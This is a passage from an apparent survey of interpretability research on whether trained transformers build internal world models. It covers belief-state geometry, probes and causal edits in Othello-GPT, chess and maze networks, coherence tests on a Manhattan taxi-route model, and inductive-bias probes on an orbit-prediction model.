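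The reason is that regression gives each independent direction of variation in the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get an enormous weight even if its correlation with the target is tiny. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight.

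Emneby and colleagues then penalised large weights in the probe, choosing the strength of the penalty by how well the resulting edits worked. The new probe's error was about 40 times as large, and its triangle was visibly distorted. But editing along its directions changed the network's predictions mostly as Bayes' rule required, and the mean squared gap between the edited and ideal predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002. So the network uses a representation of the belief, but a less exact one than the original picture suggests.

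Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention handles all positions at once, which raises the question of how a transformer computes the belief. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. In effect, attention starts from the belief one would have with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one. The corrections shrink by a constant factor for each position further back in the sequence.

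On the vacuum's log, the same rule would give 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.40 = 0.34 for CT, while the exact belief is 0.24. For CC it would give 1.14, which is too large to be a probability. Accordingly, the transformers' activations after attention formed a fractal with the wrong shape, and the small network that follows attention corrected it.

Some networks may form little of this belief-state structure. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state process and found that its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. Where a short window is enough for good predictions, training may produce little more than a predictor of this kind.

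### Different beliefs with the same next-token odds

Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents more than it needs to predict the next token. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that prefers A, and the same holds for B and C. Anything that contains the right next-token probabilities therefore also contains the belief. Testing for anything more requires a process in which different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities.

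Shai and colleagues used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a network has identified its position in the cycle and has just received the first random bit. That bit does not help it predict the next token, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the network does not retain the bit, it cannot predict the third token, and its loss will be higher one step later. Training on the next token therefore rewards a network for keeping information that only later predictions need.

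The same argument applies any number of tokens ahead. The probability that the tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_k$ come next is $\eta\, T^{(x_1)} T^{(x_2)} \cdots T^{(x_k)} \mathbf{1}$, so the belief $\eta$ determines the probability of every possible future sequence. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which studies data from several independent processes at once, notes that beliefs close to each other also imply similar futures.

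The process with the random bits has 36 distinct belief states. In the trained transformer, the distances between the representations of these states closely followed the distances between the states themselves ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit). They followed the distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). Shai and colleagues found the close fit only when they joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. No single layer contained the full geometry, and the last layer had lost much of it, presumably because the output depends only on the next-token odds.

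Theory is less definite about transformers than about recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries information forward only in its state vector, so an optimal one must keep everything relevant there. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, and *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state at the input to its output layer. The representation also need not be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the random-bit task perfectly without a linear copy of the belief geometry. Training produced a linear copy in experiments, but the theory did not require it.

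### Which statistics shape the geometry

When predicting the whole future takes a richer summary of the past than predicting the next token, a network's activations could reflect either summary. The experiments in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) separate the two. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps up, down, left or right, along a route drawn at random from all those ending at a set goal. One walker must return to the start, another must end at one of two goals, and a third must avoid obstacles. The network sees up to eight moves and predicts the next.

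The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict everything that follows. The odds for the next step contain less information. For example, a walker that has to return to the start and is already there is equally likely to go in any direction, whether it has taken two steps or eight.

The transformers represented both summaries, at different depths. Just after the first attention layer, three coordinates (the average horizontal displacement per step, the average vertical displacement per step and the logarithm of the number of steps) accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. Later layers converted these into next-step odds. Networks trained on different walkers had nearly the same geometry after attention, with similarities mostly between 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and size. Their geometries diverged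 in later layers. With the obstacles, three squares have identical next-step odds but different futures, and the coordinates still distinguished them.

Attention gives roughly equal weight to all moves so far, and the network encodes opposite moves (left and right, up and down) as opposite vectors. The average of the move vectors is therefore the displacement divided by the number of steps. A transformer needs little computation to find position this way, which may be why it represents position even where the next step doesn't depend on it.

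Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted equally well, and probes could read position and time from them too. But in these networks the coordinates were mixed with other variation and did not form a separate stage. This is compatible with the shared geometry that Riechers and colleagues found, because a linear map can extract the same shape from two networks even if that shape makes up most of the activations in one and a small part in the other. The architecture affects how prominently a network represents what the data require it to track. The grid is an easy case, though, because the moves leave no uncertainty about the walker's position.

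### Towards natural text

In all these experiments, the networks received only tokens and a penalty for poor predictions, so next-token training can produce a state representation even when nobody specifies one. The experiments don't show whether it also does so on large, messy data. Shai and colleagues' processes had three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The researchers expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network could then hold at most a compressed version, and nobody knows what the compression would discard.

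An intermediate step is to prompt a language model trained on ordinary text with artificial sequences. In Qwen-3-1.7B, Dai and colleagues recovered a noisy version of the belief triangle, and editing the encoded belief changed the model's predictions accordingly. In OLMo-2-1B, they could read the belief just as clearly, but even replacing the entire residual stream vector at the relevant position did not produce the expected change.

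In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers and found that its activations represented the estimated mean and spread of the numbers along curves. When they moved the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, the predicted numbers became too spread out partway. A linear edit can therefore distort a belief that the model represents on a curve.

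Ordinary text has no known hidden states, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes. In five of the 13 candidates, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Interventions supported only one of those five, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

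In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process in realistic text so that the correct beliefs could be calculated. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea shifted its activations at every token in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but occasionally changed to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A probe of its activations identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The probe matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

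Most of that score did not depend on knowing how the hidden state moves. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, still reached 0.41 on the original documents. The first transformer's advantage of 0.08 disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring is useless, which suggests that it had learned something about the transitions. Jerpelea did not test whether the first transformer used this knowledge to predict the text.

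## Board states in networks trained on game records

The processes in the belief-state experiments had only a handful of hidden states. A board game has far more, but the moves so far determine the position, so researchers can still calculate the correct state at every point. An ideal predictor can likewise work out the position from the list of moves, with no uncertainty. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers used game records to develop a routine that they now apply to much larger networks. They read the state from the activations with a probe, repeat the reading on an untrained network as a control, and then edit the state to see whether the output changes. An earlier paper, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), had tested whether transformers trained on chess games kept track of the pieces, but only by prompting them and checking the moves they predicted.

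### Reading the board from the activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of the disc on each one.

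Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, and the network received no rules and no information about the board's layout. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of test positions, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate on sequences not in its training data was 0.02 per cent.

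They then trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small two-layer networks, misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer.

A nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The untrained network is a control for this. Its random weights pass on a scrambled version of the moves, so a probe powerful enough to replay the game could have recovered the board from it. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent of squares wrong on the untrained network. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation, though the control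 can't rule out that the probe did the last step.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took an unfinished game, picked a square, and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps,

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and $\alpha$ is the step size. The moves in the input stayed the same. If the edited board had $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted every illegal move on the network's list and every legal one missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had merely memorised which moves tend to follow which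 would have had nothing to go on there.

In one example, the researchers changed the colour of the disc on C4 in the network's representation of the board at one layer, and the next layer restored the true colour. The correction stopped only after they repeated the edit at several layers.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes had performed poorly because the squares were labelled black or white. On the same network, they trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right on 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white never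 exceeded 75 per cent.

The new labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, who must each find a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of their own. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" can use one version of this rule at every turn. If it stored black and white, it would need two versions, or an extra step to work out which colour was to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) makes the same point about the rules and reports a matching pattern in the network's attention. In the third and fourth layers, almost every attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer) attended only to one player's moves.

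The linear probes for colour failed because colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ if black moves next and $-1$ if white does. The disc is black when $mt$ is $+1$ and white when it is $-1$. Even if the activations contain both $m$ and $t$, no linear function of the two equals their product, so a linear probe can do little more than guess the colour. It can easily recognise empty squares, since a square is empty until somebody plays on it. Just under half the board is empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the other squares at random would be right about 73 per cent of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved. A two-layer probe can compute the product itself, so the worry about nonlinear probes was probably justified for this one small step.

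### Changing one square

If a network represents the board linearly, its representation can be edited simply by adding a vector to its activations. Suppose the game record contains a single move. At the start, black holds D4 and E5, and white holds D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White then has three legal moves, C4, C6 and E6, each of which traps a black disc between the new white disc and the one on E4.

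Since white is about to move, the network should encode D5 as "yours". To make it "mine", we add a vector at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, v_{\text{D5, mine}} ,$$

where $v_{\text{D5, mine}}$ is the direction that the probe uses to recognise a "mine" disc on D5. The input still contains only the move C5, but on the edited board white holds both D5 and E4. C6 is now illegal, because the disc it would have trapped is white. C4 and E6 are still legal, and B5, D3 and F5 have become legal because they trap a black disc against D5. If the network works out its moves from the encoded board, its five most probable moves should be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. It can't have learned this list from a game, since black's first move always turns a disc and no game reaches such a board.

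Nanda and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 cases. Flipping a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The simple addition worked at least as well as the earlier method.

They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board on which that disc had not flipped. This is information about what a move changes, but it concerns a move already in the record. Predicting legal moves never requires the network to work out what the board would look like after a candidate move, so these experiments establish a state representation and say little about a transition model. (Other researchers have looked for the rules in individual neurons, as in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*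 (2025).)

From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found a correct list of legal moves at an earlier layer than a correct board, even when they checked only the squares that made those moves legal. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. But edits to the network's internal board still worked after move 30, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them. The network seems to use its internal board alongside a simpler method.

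### Seven language models

Othello-GPT was small, and all these results came from one kind of transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent.

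Yuan and Søgaard regard probes as open to spurious correlations, so they compared the models with each other instead. They took the final-layer vectors of two models on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. The unsupervised version uses no information about which vectors correspond. A second network predicts which model each vector came from, the procedure adjusts the map until those predictions fail, and a further step refines the fit. The score is the average cosine similarity of the aligned vectors, which is 100 per cent if they point in the same direction. The paper summarises the result as up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", but the similarities it lists for pairs of models range from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent.

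This score measures agreement between models without comparing either one to the actual board. Two models could agree because both encode the board, or because both encode the odds of the next move, as one would expect in a final layer. Each of the compared models was also trained on only 20,000 games. Bart and Mistral had the highest score, 97.2 per cent, yet at that stage of training both predicted illegal moves about a third of the time on random games. Models can evidently be very similar on this measure without tracking the board well. Yuan and Søgaard consider their evidence stronger than that of the probing studies, but it is weaker on whether a network represents the board state, because it includes no comparison to actual boards and no edits. It does show that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves.

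### Chess and the strength of the players

Researchers had less success with networks trained on human Othello games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there were too few of these games. Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time, so the networks also had to learn how to spell a move. The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

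Each square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece. A linear probe classified squares into these 13 categories with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent when applied to an untrained network. The probes again labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours". Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions after white's moves and another on positions after black's.

For the causal test, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves. In 5,000 positions, 92.0 per cent of the moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5 per cent for the unedited network. The edit did more than discourage the network from moving that piece. Only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal only if the piece was gone. Some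 of these moved another piece onto the square that the network now encoded as empty. In one example, the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

The moves determine the board position but not the players' strength, and the network never received their ratings. Strong and weak players make different moves in the same position, so estimating strength helps predict the next character. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on Elo, the standard chess rating system. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network.

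Karvonen then subtracted the network's average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong ones, and added the resulting vector to the network's activations while it played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. In ordinary games, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, but subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. The probe had classified 99.4 per cent of such games as the work of weak players. The network probably predicted weak moves after a weak-looking opening, even though it was capable of better ones. Its estimate of the players' skill thus influenced its moves much as a belief about a hidden state would. These results don't show whether the network considered future moves, which researchers have investigated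 in chess engines.

### Mazes

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers to solve mazes on grids of up to seven by seven cells. The input listed every connection between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start and the target. The network had to output the path between them. The two best networks solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes and differed mainly in how they encoded each token's position.

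Earlier researchers had found representations of the maze with linear probes but struggled to edit them. Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. It is designed to separate features in superposition and does not need labels. They then used simple decision trees to identify the features that indicated a particular connection. Each connection had a single feature in one network and two in the other, where one of the two was the same for every connection. This second arrangement may be why edits along a single probe direction had failed.

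Switching on the feature for a missing connection in a maze could make a network plan a path through a wall. Switching a feature off was less effective at closing a passage. One of the networks failed whenever the input listed more connections than its training inputs had, but adding a connection through its activations still worked in 35 per cent of cases.

These edits are good evidence that the networks use an encoded maze to find the path, but weaker evidence that they worked out the maze, since the input already lists the connections. The encoded maze may therefore not count as learned under Li and colleagues' 2025 criterion. The Othello board meets that criterion much more convincingly, because determining the discs' colours from the moves requires working out the flips.

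### Objections to the evidence from games

A probe may find a board that the network does not use, as Hazineh and colleagues found in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The transformer predicted legal Othello moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. But when they replaced the encoded board with a different one, the predictions did not change to match, as they did in a four-layer network. Even in an eight-layer network, edits to either of the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were nearly at their most accurate there. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accordingly count something as a representation only if it helps cause the output. The larger Othello networks and the chess networks meet this requirement, but some newer results do not yet.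 Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, can read from Othello-GPT whether a move is legal and which rule an illegal move breaks, but they leave the causal test to future work.

High accuracy can also come from easy parts of the task. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that one can predict about 80 per cent of squares on the Othello board from who placed each disc and when, without calculating any flips. The linear probe for black and white was right on only 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network computes the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right on 99 per cent and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the simple prediction and a perfect score. The simple prediction leaves out only the flips, so the network must represent their effects.

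The choice of labels is harder to dismiss, because researchers can only probe for what they think of. If everyone had kept using the labels black and white, the linear representation would have gone unnoticed, a danger that Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that learned representations often fail to match the natural variables of a subject. A failed probe therefore means little until researchers have tried other labels. A successful probe is stronger evidence if an edit along the same direction changes the output as predicted, since an arbitrary labelling would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves on a board that could never arise in play. Methods without labels only partly solve the problem. The maze study still needed labels to identify the features it had found. Cao and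 colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Chess and Othello are small, closed worlds with 64 squares and fixed rules, and the game record contains everything needed to reconstruct the position. Two experiments relax these conditions a little. The chess network estimated the strength of the players, which the rules do not determine and for which the record gives only indirect evidence. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on several Othello-like games with different rules. A linear probe from one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in another almost as well as that game's own probe, so the representation was not tied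 to a single set of rules. But researchers can still check the activations against a short, complete description of each of these games, and nobody has such a description of the world that ordinary text is about.

When different orders of moves lead to the same position, a network with a single coherent state representation should predict the same continuations after each. Editing one square and checking the next move does not test whether it does.

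## Testing for a coherent map through behaviour

Different orders of moves can produce the same Othello board, and different routes can lead to the same street corner. Researchers can check from a network's outputs alone whether it accepts the same continuations in each case. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed this check into a test for any world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They applied it to networks that had learned to predict taxi routes through Manhattan, and concluded that the networks' street maps were incoherent. Two years later, another group examined the internals of one of these networks and found an accurate map.

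### Why legal next moves are not enough

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network gives a non-zero probability to exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence, it accepts exactly the legal sequences. Perfect next-token prediction would therefore be enough to show a coherent map, but a nearly perfect score is only weak evidence of one. For example, in a version of Connect Four where the players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, a program that always picks a column at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full one. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, although the program contains no information about the board.

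The program does well because different states usually allow the same next moves and differ only in which later moves they allow. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long, so a test that checks one move at a time can miss the difference.

### Compression and distinction

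Suppose a robot vacuum starts on tile 1 of a corridor with five tiles, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the commands L and R move it one tile left or right. A command that would drive it into a wall is illegal. The sequences RRL and RLR both take it to tile 2, while RRR takes it to tile 4.

The commands L and R are both legal on tile 2 and on tile 4, so the next command alone can't distinguish the two tiles. The sequence LL distinguishes them because it is legal from tile 4 but hits the wall from tile 2. LL, LRLL and RLLL are the only continuations of up to four commands that are legal from tile 4 and fail from tile 2 only at the last command.

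Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1 per cent. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let $B$ be those in $D$ that become illegal only at the last token. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat B$ be the corresponding sets for what the network accepts. The two distinction scores are

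$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|} .$$

Suppose a network accepts all the right continuations after RRR. After RRL it correctly rejects LL and LRLL, but it accepts RLLL, which would hit the wall, and rejects LRR, which is legal. The true differences between the two tiles are LL, LRLL and RLLL, and the network's output reflects two of these three, so its recall is 2/3. The network treats the tiles differently on LL, LRLL and LRR, and two of these three are true differences, so its precision is also 2/3.

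The compression score uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state, such as RRL and RLR, so the same continuations should be valid after both. A pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both sequences and 0 if it accepts any continuation after only one of them. The final score is an average over many pairs.

### The taxi network

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination, and then the moves as compass directions such as N or SW. The state was the current intersection and the destination. Their best network, a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, learned from 91 million random walks through the city.

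By the usual measures it did extremely well. More than 99 per cent of its top predictions were legal moves, and a linear probe read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with 99 per cent accuracy. Its distinction scores were nearly perfect too, at 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall. But its compression score was only 0.50. (Networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 or less.)

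Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of places. Their procedure kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could account for a move. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they randomly mislabelled moves in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional, unrelated slips.

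The control does not rule out a driver who has a perfect map but mistakes one corner for another. That driver will also make turns that look absurd on the real streets, and these errors are not random relabellings.

Vafa and colleagues also forced the taxi to take detours by replacing some of the network's moves with other legal ones. When they replaced half of its moves at random, 97 per cent of its routes were still valid. When they replaced three quarters at random, 74 per cent were valid. This fell to 51 per cent when they replaced the same share of moves with the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

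A version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of equivalent openings alike. Language models did poorly on these tests in puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21.

### The map inside the taxi network

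In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network trained on random walks. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave every intersection its own direction. They then checked whether, on new rides, the activations were closest to the average for the taxi's actual position. At layer 18, this was true at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

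Beckmann and colleagues edited this position to test whether the network used it. In each test scene, the taxi had made one move and stood one move from its goal. The researchers picked another intersection that was also one move from the goal but required a different move to reach it. At layer 11, they subtracted the direction for the true position and added the one for the other intersection. In 93 per cent of 200 scenes, the network then chose the move that would have reached the goal from the new position. It never did so without an edit, and random intersection directions produced that move 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes, which may slightly inflate the result. Over all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit raised the average probability of the correct move for the new position from 10.0 to 56.9 per cent.

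The network also encodes how the streets connect. The researchers inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise averaged prompt and fed in a move. For 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, the direction that grew most, out of 4,516 candidates, was that of the correct next intersection. They also trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict where a move would lead. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal moves from intersections they had not seen in training, including moves the taxi never made. Manhattan's regular grid may have helped the probes, but the first experiment didn't use any trained probes. A position and a move together activate the next position, as in a transition model. The experiments don't show that the network compares the results of several moves before it picks one.

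Finding the destination depends on a separate mechanism, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Two directions in the activations encode the bearing from the taxi to its goal. When the researchers removed them, at least 99.5 per cent of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

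Superposition explains this. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 90 per cent of the variation among the directions for 4,516 intersections lies in 244 of them. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other intersection's direction averages 48 degrees. A signal of strength $s$ for the true position therefore also registers as about $0.67s$ for that other intersection, so the true position leads by only about $s/3$.

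In rides where the network briefly confused two intersections but recovered, the median signal strength was 360, giving a lead of about 120, while the noise along a typical intersection's direction was 56. In the most severe failures, the median signal was 171 and the lead was about 57, about the same as the noise, and an unrelated intersection could become the most active.

Most confusions do no harm. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a move that is legal at the mistaken position is often legal at the true one. The network also uses its recent positions to update the current one, which helps it recover. When the researchers removed all past positions from rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current intersection only 14.8 per cent of the time, down from 99.8 per cent. When they kept the last six positions, the figure was 91.7 per cent.

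The signal was weakest in situations that training had rarely covered. The typical distance to the goal was nine moves at the start of a training ride, but 32 moves for the random pairs used to reconstruct the map. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the goal made up 0.1 per cent of states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in the reconstruction test. Yet they accounted for 57.4 per cent of the rides that went off the map. Forced detours put the taxi in the same conditions.

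The compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection. The network made its errors later, during the continuations. A pair passes only if every move in all 30 sampled continuations stays above the threshold. At 70 moves per continuation, each pair has 2,100 chances to fail. If one move in 2,000 fell below the threshold at random, only 35 per cent of pairs would pass. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the goal from within four moves to more than 60 moves away, the score dropped from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore mostly measured whether the network could keep track of its position over many moves.

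### What the repair leaves unexplained

If a weak position signal causes the errors, strengthening it should prevent them. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection to the model's activations at layer 11. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. On detours, where three quarters of moves could be replaced by the least likely legal one, the success rate rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

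The repair prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides, but only a quarter of the failures under detours and a third of the failures in the compression test. Some detour failures involve no illegal move. In a run of 10,000 rides, 10.7 per cent ended with the taxi stopping in the wrong place. Preventing other illegal moves may require a stronger edit, or edits at several layers, as in Othello-GPT. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining failures have another cause.

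It is also unclear why the signal weakens. When the researchers changed only the destination, from a nearby place to a distant one, the signal weakened in 86.5 per cent of cases. They suspect that the network learned to weaken it, but could not identify a purpose. Because they calculated the true position themselves, the repair shows that the network can use a clear signal, but not how it could produce one.

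The earlier test is still valid by its own definition. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world as accepting all of its legal sequences and no others, and the network does not do that. But they were wrong to infer from this failure that the network's internal map was faulty.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A good internal model should also help a network learn new tasks about the same world. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained on orbits resembles Kepler's description or Newton's law.

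Vafa and colleagues use a method called the inductive-bias probe. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others. The probe tests this tendency by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing its training on a new and usually much smaller dataset. In the corridor, for example, we could randomly label each tile 0 or 1, then fine-tune the network on 100 command sequences, each paired with the label of the tile where it ends. We would then have the network predict the labels of new sequences, and repeat the whole procedure with 100 different labellings. If the network sorts sequences by tile, two that end on the same tile should always get the same label, and two that end on different tiles should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues score both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect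 and 0 is uninformative.

They ran this experiment on a five-tile corridor with an extra command for staying put. The transformer always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same tile alike and 0.68 for separating different tiles. On Othello, another transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than a network that had not been trained on games before the fine-tuning. It tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, even though the position could be read from that network for almost every intersection. Grouping by legal moves therefore doesn't prove that finer distinctions are absent.

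Another result in the 2025 paper fits poorly with its pessimistic conclusion about Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, a transformer already trained on game records was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training. The first transformer had evidently learned something about the board that carried over to the new task.

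For the orbit experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} ,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of planet and star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The predictions were poor. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none resembled Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even contain the distance. As a control, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's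 law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so the formulas could just as well be five poor summaries of a single irregular function. Either way, the network had not derived a usable law of force from what it had learned about orbits.

### Changing the training, or the test

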